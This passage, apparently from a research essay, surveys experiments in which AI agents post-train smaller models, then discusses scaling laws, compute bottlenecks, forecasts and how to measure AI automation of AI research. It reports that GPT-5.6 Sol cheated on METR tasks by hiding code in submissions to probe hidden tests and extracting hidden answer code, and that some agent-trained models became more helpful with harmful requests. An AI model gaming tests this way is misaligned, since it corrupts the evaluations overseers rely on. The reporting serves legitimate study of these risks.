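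With the Thinking model as the reference, the same work closes only 72% of the gap (39.0 / 53.8). Zhou and colleagues use the Instruct model as their main yardstick, but the Thinking model is arguably the fairer comparison, because both it and the agents' model write out their reasoning before answering. Either way, four agents with no research advice produced a competent general assistant, a much greater achievement than the specialist models in PostTrainBench.

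### What the agents combined

The agents combined four known methods, and their score on the development suite rose at each stage.

The agents started with supervised fine-tuning, and each put together 300,000 to 600,000 examples covering all six abilities. At this stage, the best of the models that went into the final model scored 49.7, up from 16.1 for the base model.

The agents continued with reinforcement learning, using rewards that a program could calculate. Agent 3 read its model's failed answers and found that many had got stuck repeating the same text. The loops appeared under greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most probable token, and five of the six tests used this setting. Reinforcement learning didn't remove the loops because it normally trains on randomly sampled answers, which rarely loop.

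Agent 3 rewrote the training program so that a quarter of the attempts used greedy decoding. Answers that looped now got no reward, so training discouraged loops. In the agent's own small test, loops fell from 86 to 18. The other agents copied the change within six hours, and the best score reached 61.7.

Next, the agents merged their models by averaging the weights. They also tried moving the result further away from the base model:

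new weight = base weight + f × (merged weight − base weight)

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.60 in the merged one, setting f to 1.2 gives 0.62. Extrapolating this way improved logic but somewhat reduced knowledge. Merging and extrapolation together raised the best score to 65.5.

In the last stage, self-distillation, a merged model wrote four answers to each training problem. The agents kept the shortest correct answer and trained the model on it. The final score was 66.1, or 67.3 when Zhou and colleagues remeasured it with longer limits.

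None of these methods is new, but finding the loops and working out why ordinary training had missed them is the kind of diagnosis researchers are paid to do. The work was also cheap, at about $10,800 for the GPUs at rental prices and $1,074 for the agents' own model calls.

The person running the experiment gave the agents no research advice, but sent a message that changed how they worked together. For almost 16 hours, the agents sometimes read one another's files but did not share any models. The operator then told them that the result would count for the team, a rule missing from their instructions. One agent fetched a teammate's model 56 seconds later. From hour 21 onwards, every new best model combined work by several agents.

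### Early agreement and unchecked answers

All four agents settled on the same main data source within the first hour: AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public collection of long worked solutions. It supplied 76% to 87% of the public examples in each agent's first mixture. The agents looked at 43 of the 447 available datasets and used 27. They never ran a controlled comparison between their main source and another.

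At hour 36, Agent 3 noticed that all the team's models depended on this collection and trained a new one on other data. The new model scored about 55, compared with about 62 for the team's best, so the agent dropped it. A second alternative did no better. These results don't prove that the first choice was right, because the team had put far more work into refining the models built on it.

The score passed 60 within a day, and the remaining three days added about seven points. The last six points cost roughly $8,000 of the $11,800. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agents ran out of different ideas. The four agents were copies of one model and had similar habits, so more copies might have added little variety.

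The agents were careful about the form of their data, rejecting solutions that were too long and removing 1,093 examples that their program could not score. But they rarely checked whether the answers were correct. One agent said that some of the supposedly correct answers looked "like noise" and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it. Wrong answers are especially harmful in reinforcement learning, because the program rewards the model for making the same mistake.

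### Ten agents, judged by people

Huang and colleagues told each of ten agents to train the strongest model it could, without naming a target test. The starting model has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. It had never learned to end an answer, so every agent had to teach it to do so.

All ten agents produced a working assistant. The researchers measured how much of the gap each assistant closed on 12 benchmarks and took the median. GPT-6 Astra's model had the highest median, at 76%, and the other nine were between 32% and 57%.

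Unlike OpenAI, Huang and colleagues did not cap the score. The model trained by Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.7% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, against 21.7% for NVIDIA's version. Even if the base model had scored zero, the agent's gain would be 307% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's version, enough to add more than 25 percentage points to an average over 12 benchmarks. Using the median limits the effect of one such result. The comparison also favors the agent's model, which reasoned at length, while NVIDIA's answered with reasoning off.

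More computation did not reliably produce a better model. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours because the model it had trained answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test that Gemini had written, which was evidently too easy. Even so, people preferred this model to two others whose agents had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

For the human evaluation, visitors to a conference and a website asked a question, read answers from two unnamed models and voted. The researchers converted the votes into ratings, on a scale where a 100-point lead means a model should win 64% of the votes. NVIDIA's version scored 1,182 points and Astra's model 1,161, which means NVIDIA's should win about 53% of the votes.

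People tended to prefer longer answers with more formatting. After a statistical adjustment for this preference, the two models scored almost the same, at 1,094 and 1,095. The adjustment is useful, but it also discounts some real quality when a longer answer is better because it contains more information.

In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model, three more days, and 500 more GPU-hours. The median share of the gap that Astra's model closed rose to 87%. Eight of the ten agents' models moved closer to NVIDIA's version in the adjusted human ratings. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most. Its model had written very short answers, and their median length grew from 61 tokens to 508.

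Some of these gains may come from the agents' extra time and computation rather than from the votes. Benchmark scores rose little alongside them, typically by only two percentage points of the gap. Astra's model was again level with NVIDIA's after the adjustment. Without the adjustment, NVIDIA's version led by 93 points. In an extra round, NVIDIA's version won 39 of 65 direct comparisons and Astra's model won 18.

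### Safety that nobody asked for

The instructions in RSI Arena did not mention safety, and some of the trained models became more dangerous. StrongREJECT measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so a lower score is better. The base model scored 16.9. After the first stage, the models trained by Gemini, Grok and Muse scored 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4.

The base model refused 61% of the harmful requests, and its other answers were seldom good enough to be useful, so its low score was not a sign of caution. Gemini's model refused slightly fewer, 54%, but had become much more competent. NVIDIA's version refused 99%.

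In the second stage, harmful help from the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash rose from 2.6 to 24.5, although people liked the model better. The DeepSeek, Gemini and Muse models improved on the same test, so training on human votes had no consistent effect on safety. An agent told to make the strongest model may not preserve a property that nobody measures during training.

Cheating was less of a problem than in PostTrainBench. Huang and colleagues found no training on test sets. GPT-6 Astra twice found benchmark questions in its data, removed them and restarted training from the base model. The researchers had also made some cheating difficult, for example by keeping the keys for outside services on a separate machine and accepting only models linked to a completed training job.

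### Comparing the new models with their creators

None of these experiments demonstrates a more capable successor, because all three compare the trained models with starting models and models built by people, not with the agents that trained them. Huang and colleagues state that their agents trained a separate, smaller model and remained unchanged.

Other results suggest that the creators were far ahead of the models they trained. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. After the first stage of RSI Arena, the model Astra had trained scored no higher than 21.7% on AIME 2026, a much easier test. Because the tests differ, these scores don't measure the size of the gap, but nobody would expect the smaller model to outscore Astra on either test.

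Function calling is the task on which a small model is most likely to beat the agent that trained it. A small model trained only for this task gets 91%, but both would have to be tested to know whether it beats the agent. If it did, it would be a specialist, like the chess engine written by a language model.

Zhou and colleagues could make the missing comparison cheaply by giving Opus 5.5 the same held-out questions, with the same limits on answers. Opus 5.5 would probably do much better on broad ability, given the small model's size. The agents achieved a narrower result: the model they trained matched one of Alibaba's models from the same starting point.

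### Ability inherited from stronger models

The agents in Athanor obeyed a ban on direct calls to teacher models. But they trained on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a collection of solutions recorded from a stronger model, so they were indirectly distilling that model.

The scores give a rough idea of how much this helped. Of the 50 points that the agents gained on the development suite, 33.6 came in the fine-tuning stage, which relied mostly on this collection. The other 16.4 came from reinforcement learning, merging and self-distillation, which used no new answers from a stronger model. The split is approximate because fine-tuning came first. Its share includes the gain from teaching the model to answer in the right form, and the later stages might have achieved little without it.

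RSI Arena's rules allowed distillation from public models. The agents most often used Tülu 3, a public dataset partly generated with stronger models. Grok 4.7 downloaded NVIDIA's version, confirmed that the licence allowed distillation, and trained on the answers, but did not use them for its final model.

Some agents in PostTrainBench wrote training data themselves. To train Gemma-3-4B to give health advice, Opus 4.5 made up patients' questions and wrote suitable answers. This is a legitimate way to improve a small model, and it passes on knowledge that the agent already has.

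Training on stronger models' solutions didn't give the agents an unfair advantage, because Alibaba had also distilled its small Qwen3 models from larger ones. But the result is limited evidence about whether agents could build a more capable successor, since an agent trying to surpass the best existing model would have no solutions from a stronger model to train on. Researchers could test how much the result depends on such solutions by repeating Athanor with only human-written data and problems that a program can check.

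Agents can also gain skill from people. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.4 scored 23.21% with an ordinary command line. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave it tools containing experienced engineers' procedures for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records, and its score rose to 26.94%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker agent, gained twice as much, rising from 12.13% to 19.58%. Each agent used the same model in both conditions, so the gains came from the engineers' procedures.

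The tools also depended on one another. With Qwen3-4B as the starting model, GPT-5.4 scored 26.7% without the tools and 32.6% with all of them. When Yu and colleagues removed only the training tools, its score fell to 20.2%, lower than with no tools.

Such guidance may matter less as agents improve. Zhou and colleagues found that earlier versions of their system, which prescribed more of the procedure, hindered stronger agents more than they helped them. Another approach is to train the agent to do post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a supply of practice tasks, with records of agents' attempts as training data. If this works, the agent itself would get better at post-training, unlike the creators in the other experiments.

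## From small experiments to frontier training runs

The agents in Athanor and PostTrainBench could train a model, look at its score and try again. The developers of a frontier model have to choose its training recipe based on the results of much smaller runs, so an agent could be excellent at improving small models and still pick the wrong recipe for a large one.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

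Developers train a series of small models with increasing amounts of compute, record the loss of each, and fit a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to the compute of the planned run. The usual curve is a power law:

L(C) = E + k × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Fitting the curve gives k and α. The exponent α determines how fast extra compute reduces the avoidable part of the loss, L − E. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute reduces L − E by 11%.

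Suppose two recipes have the same E, and we measure compute, C, in multiples of the smallest run. The avoidable loss is 1.00 × C^(−0.05) for recipe A and 1.20 × C^(−0.07) for recipe B.

| Compute | Avoidable loss, recipe A | Avoidable loss, recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 9,100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

An agent that tries both recipes with up to 100 units of compute and keeps the one with the lower loss will choose A. But A would need about 6.5 times as much compute to match the loss B reaches with a million units.

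In the small runs, B's disadvantage shrinks from 20% to 9% between 1 and 100 units, so a careful researcher would extend both curves and notice that they cross. But the predicted crossing is very sensitive to errors in the exponent. If noise makes B's exponent look like 0.065 instead of 0.07, the crossing moves from 9,100 units to about 190,000.

Human experts have made a mistake of this kind. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that following these laws gave large models too little text, and that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Their correction became known as Chinchilla scaling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's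 models. The two rules perform about equally well in the range Kaplan tested, but their results diverge above it.

Even so, *From AGI to ASI* describes scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, though simple ones sometimes break down.

### How much past progress depended on scale

An earlier study by Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations responsible. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

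Most of the components gave gains of less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch from LSTMs, the kind of network that came before transformers, they gave a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the individual gains. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixtures of experts brings the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to each architecture. The transformers' advantage grew with scale. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. But old-style and modern transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the later refinements gave about the same advantage at every size.

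Extending these curves to 2023 levels of compute gives an efficiency gain of 352 times from the switch to transformers and a further factor of 3.7 from Chinchilla scaling. Including the smaller innovations brings the total to about 3,360 times, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The two innovations whose benefit grows with scale account for 10.4 of the total's 11.7 doublings, or 88%.

The 88% is uncertain because it depends on a long extrapolation from tiny models. The two innovations still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers made the gap between the exponents 25% larger or smaller. But they did not run experiments on data, which may matter a great deal. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026.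 They found that data explained more of the progress in pretraining than model design did. Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI* attributes most efficiency gains to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

The narrower finding, that some innovations become more valuable with scale, is better supported. An agent that experiments only on small models should be good at finding refinements that help equally at every size, but it could easily undervalue an innovation like the transformer, which becomes more valuable with scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might make small models worse and large ones better, and an agent that tests only small models would discard these.

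Measured progress also depends on the baseline. In one extrapolation, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but makes no progress relative to ordinary transformers because its advantage over them stays at a factor of two.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that the benefit of past algorithms depended on scale. But they suggest that developers may have found such algorithms because their compute kept growing and they wanted ways to use it. With a fixed supply of chips, people or AI systems might look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but the leading laboratories have not had to try it, because their compute has grown every year.

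### Do agents' improvements carry over?

In a modest-scale project called autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, had a coding agent change the training code of a small language model. According to Znews' *Thử nghiệm gây chấn động giới AI*, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 ways to speed up training. When Karpathy applied them to a larger model, training became 11% more efficient.

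The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that Karpathy had already spent months tuning the small model's training setup by hand, and that in one night an agent still found adjustments he had missed. Some of these adjustments affected one another, which makes them hard for a person to find but easy for a systematic search.

The 11% improvement is good evidence that changes found by an agent can help a larger model. But the training program was only 630 lines of Python, and Karpathy acknowledged that the method would need many more tools at the scale of a frontier laboratory. He still expects those laboratories to adopt it, with agents tuning small models and passing ideas on to be tested on larger ones.

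At least one discovery by an AI system, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for Gemini, has reached frontier training. A faster kernel performs the same calculation in less time, so engineers can measure the gain directly on real hardware. But a new learning rate or data mixture changes how the model learns, and a large model may respond differently from a small one. For example, the supervision methods that Anthropic's agents discovered did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

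Agents have meanwhile become much better at speeding up the training of small models. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 models in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in just under nine days. Research by METR, which Cunningham and colleagues summarise, suggests that spending more on agents helps only up to a point. On a similar task, agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

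### Research needs ideas and experiments

Testing an idea at several sizes uses a lot of compute. If AI greatly increases the supply of ideas while the number of chips stays the same, research may speed up only a little. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function, to study this:

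F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is the thinking done by people and AI systems. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of K and L. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

If γ is 0.5 and we hold compute at 1, increasing the amount of thinking has these effects:

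| Thinking (L) | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

If substitutability is low (σ below 1), even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers can at most double research effort in this example, because they are all waiting for experiments. If substitutability is high (σ above 1), they can make up for the shortage of experiments by designing better ones and running fewer, so research effort can grow without limit.

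Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory should use σ% more compute per researcher. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that research labor can replace compute quite easily.

They then counted the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, instead of its raw compute, because useful experiments may have to grow as frontier models do. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in this model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all. The result reversed because compute became much cheaper over the decade, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive.

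Which estimate is more accurate depends partly on how well small experiments predict large runs. If researchers can extrapolate from runs a thousandth the size of frontier runs, they can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. But a fixed ratio doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the small runs still have to grow along with the frontier. To remove it, an AI would have to learn to extrapolate from runs that are a smaller and smaller fraction of the frontier's size.

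The data can't settle the question, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every laboratory in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the estimates if the true ratio changed over the decade, but not if it stayed constant.

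Later work has not resolved the conflict. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers or twice as much compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also uses a constant-elasticity formula, but applies it to different research tasks and leaves the bottleneck in experimental compute for future work.

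Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale. In past data, multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 raised a model's score by roughly 6.5 points. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% (1/6.5).

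Anthropic's engineers reported that their productivity rose fourfold while Claude models gained about 16 points. This averages 9% a point, and the engineers probably overestimated their gain. Recent points may have been worth more than early ones, though. A value below 15% would not prevent an AI from building one successor more capable than itself, but a series of successors would slow down unless people kept adding resources.

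### From an improvement to a finished successor

An improvement also has to make it into a model that works. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, represents this in a simple model of AI research with a reproduction number, R, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χ × a / h

The recursive gain, a, measures how much a more capable AI could raise the productivity of later research if there were no obstacles. The fraction χ is the part of this gain that remains in a validated successor after testing, training and deployment. The hardening rate, h (σ in Burtsev's notation), measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. A small gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1.

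Suppose a is 3 and h is 2. If half the potential gain survives, R is 0.75 and the effect fades. If 80% survives, R is 1.2 and the effect grows, even though the AI is no better at finding improvements. An agent might find ten changes that speed up a small model, but four might fail when researchers repeat the experiment and three more might fail at a larger size. A laboratory could raise χ with better experiments or faster review, even if people still did much of the reviewing, while a fully autonomous agent could have a low χ if most of its changes failed.

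Burtsev's model also includes the time it takes for a gain to lead to better research. A small gain can grow by at most a factor of R per development cycle, however many researchers or agents work in parallel. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can grow by at most 44% a year.

These numbers are illustrative. Burtsev says that existing evidence does not separately identify a, χ or h, so the model can't establish whether AI development has passed the threshold. Under the model, rapid progress is weak evidence that it has, because a laboratory that doubles its spending may improve its models faster without changing R.

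### Hardware and real-world tests

The computer scientist Peter Bentley objects that the self-improvement loop doesn't include hardware or real-world testing. An AI can rewrite a training program in minutes, but people still have to build chip factories, power stations and data centres. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the available hardware has twice the capacity that human-level AI needs, but far more capable AI needs 100 times as much compute, so hardware still delays that step.

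The usual reply is that software gains alone may be enough. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that better hardware has increased the compute available per dollar by about 1.5 times a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. At those rates, a laboratory with a fixed set of chips could gain as much from one year of software progress as from nearly three years of hardware progress.

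That rate may not last without new chips, since algorithms improved in the past while compute was growing rapidly, and some of the most important ones needed large scale to show their full benefit. The reply is more convincing for a single successor, because the software only has to improve enough for the new model to surpass its creator, and people will keep building data centres in the meantime.

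Patel's answer to a related objection suggests that researchers can do much of the testing entirely on computers. They can measure a model's loss on text it hasn't trained on, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu, a critic Patel quotes, replies that most of the work is finding a measure that models can't game. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI research will speed up progress on work that is easy to check, such as optimising code, but not bring similar gains elsewhere. The resulting model might program much better than its creator without being more capable across a broad range of tasks.

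### Forecasts of different events

The forecasts of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, seem to be more than a decade apart, but they are about different events. Clark's appeared in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026. Erdil's come from a November 2026 debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

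| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | A frontier model is able to train its own successor with no human involvement | 60% or more by the end of 2028; 30% for 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI companies fully automate the AI research process | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Erdil | AI improves its own software so much, on fixed compute, that years of progress take months | 10–20% within three years |
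| Erdil | "Full automation" | Median of 2040 |

Clark forecasts an ability, so his forecast could come true even if people chose to stay involved in training. He doesn't specify how much better the successor has to be. His main reason is that AI development is mostly engineering, and agents can work on their own for longer and longer. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. That length rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. Clark gives a lower probability for 2027 because he thinks AI research also needs some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a major way.

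Clark expects an AI to train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a demonstration with a non-frontier model. He says frontier models may be harder because they cost far more and depend on the work of many people.

Erdil's median of 2040 means he thinks full automation is as likely to come after that year as before it. Patel doesn't define full automation when summarising the debate, but in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil discussed AI that could do "literally everything" a remote worker can do. That is much broader than training a model, so an AI could train its own successor in 2028 and full automation could still be more than a decade away.

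Erdil's shorter-term forecast is more relevant to the compute bottleneck. He doubts that better AI could keep improving its own software by many orders of magnitude with a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed data. He thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence. Kokotajlo puts the probability of such improvement above 50%. He expects progress to accelerate once AI research is fully automatic, and today's limitations, such as models' need for large amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly.

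Clark has said that if his forecast fails and no frontier model can train its own successor by the end of 2028, he will take it as a sign that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent something new to fix it.

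## Measuring progress towards a more capable successor

AI companies publish many figures on how much AI helps them, but most are only indirect evidence of whether Clark's forecast has come true. A model can score well on research tasks, write most of a company's code and speed up the company's progress while people remain responsible for making each new model better than the last. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

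### Scores on research tasks

Tests of research skill are furthest from the question, because they measure what a model might contribute to a successor without examining any successor.

Sol scored 57.9% on OpenAI's internal index of self-improvement skills. The Decoder reports that this was 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous main model, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 41.7%. Luna scored 41.9%, so by this measure it is about as good at AI research as GPT-5.5.

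The GPT-5.6 system card describes five tests of these skills. Four cover debugging, writing kernels, pretraining a small model and post-training one. The fifth, MLE-Bench Revised, has 72 machine learning problems, many from Kaggle competitions. An agent can submit up to three trial solutions and see how each scores. OpenAI then ranks the agent's final solution against a set of strong solutions that AI produced with extra computation. The ranking is useful for comparing models with each other, but it doesn't show how they compare with human experts.

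OpenAI has also dropped two older tests. Models had nearly reached the maximum score on one, and the other contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. An index built from such tests has to change every year or so, which makes long trends hard to follow.

Anthropic also scores Claude on its engineers' real work. For problems with no clear specification, its success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another Claude judges whether each session succeeded, and if it is too lenient, the rate will be inflated. Engineers may also hand over harder problems as Claude improves, which would hide some of the progress.

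### Time horizons and the problem of cheating

METR's time horizon puts many software tasks on one scale. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. A simple version of the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, and b controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance is 50%. It is measured in the time a person would take, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may complete or fail a 12-hour task in 20 minutes.

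METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same controller. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

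The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

An invented example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model solves 50% of the tasks that take a person 12 hours and 30% of those that take 40 hours. Its horizon is 12 hours. If half of its failures were cheating attempts that produced the right output, counting them as successes raises the two rates to 75% and 65%. The curve through these points falls to 50% at about 190 hours, which becomes the new horizon, even though the longest task takes only 40 hours.

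None of the three ways to handle a cheating attempt is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. If METR leaves these attempts out, it has no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR normally counts them as failures, but it does not consider any of the three results a robust measurement.

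METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can also influence how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different horizon if someone rewrote the instructions. OpenAI attributes Sol's behaviour partly to training that made it more persistent.

METR based its judgement that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI ability. Even without cheating, the test is reaching its limit, well short of the months it takes to develop a frontier model. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and said this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

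### What shares and output measure

Records of real work show more directly what AI contributes to a company's next model. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged to production, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's code and the remaining lines include automatically generated files. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

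In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Claude also seems to have added to other code more than it has replaced it. Up to a fifth of the lines merged now don't have Claude's name on them, and a fifth of eight is 1.6, so an engineer may merge up to 1.6 times as many lines without Claude's name as in 2024, though automatic generators write some of those.

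When engineers produce more code, the additional code may have little value. A post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argued that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

Some of the additional work is useful but would never have been a priority. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presumably would not have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes made its service more reliable but did not amount to four years of progress on its next model.

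### Why a share is not a speed-up

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 9 hours. The other 10 hours of work don't change, so the project takes 19 hours, and the whole is 100/19, or about 5.3, times faster. As a formula, Amdahl's law is:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

The share of the original working time that AI accelerates is p, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

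The share of code that AI writes can't simply be used as p, because engineers do much more than write code. Suppose they spend 40 of the 100 hours writing code, and AI makes 80% of that work ten times faster. The coding then takes 11.2 hours, 8 by hand and 3.2 with AI. The project still needs 60 hours of meetings, planning, reviewing and waiting for results. The total is 71.2 hours, so the project goes only 1.4 times faster although AI writes 80% of the code. The gain would be smaller if people had to spend longer reviewing the AI's code.

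In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tries to measure how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. It also covers how well people can oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its compute. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the research measure uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works with no person in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that it "leads" the work.

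By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Epoch AI has also published a list of more than sixty AI research tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, on its own scale from 0 to 5. A breakdown by task is more informative than a single total, because a company could automate most of its research work and still depend on people for a few essential tasks.

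Anthropic based its figures on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for these measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. If the AI rater is too generous to other AI systems, it will inflate the share of work that Claude is said to lead.

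At AL4, a person still decides what to ask for and supervises the result, so the 26% is not the share of research that Claude directs. If the figure is a share of working time, doing all of that work instantly while the rest took as long as before would make research only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real speed-up could be greater, because Claude also helps with most of the other work.

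### What employees report

Asking people how much faster they work avoids the problem with counting lines of code, but depends on their judgement. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which was meant to exclude work like the 800 fixes.

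Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases, and METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had also criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

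By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The answers came from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated them as very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the whole company's.

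Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up research labour would need to be converted into an estimate of overall progress. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a Y-fold acceleration of AI research labour as AI help that is worth as much to a company as having its employees work Y times faster. Experiments still take as long as before, so research as a whole speeds up by less than a factor of Y.

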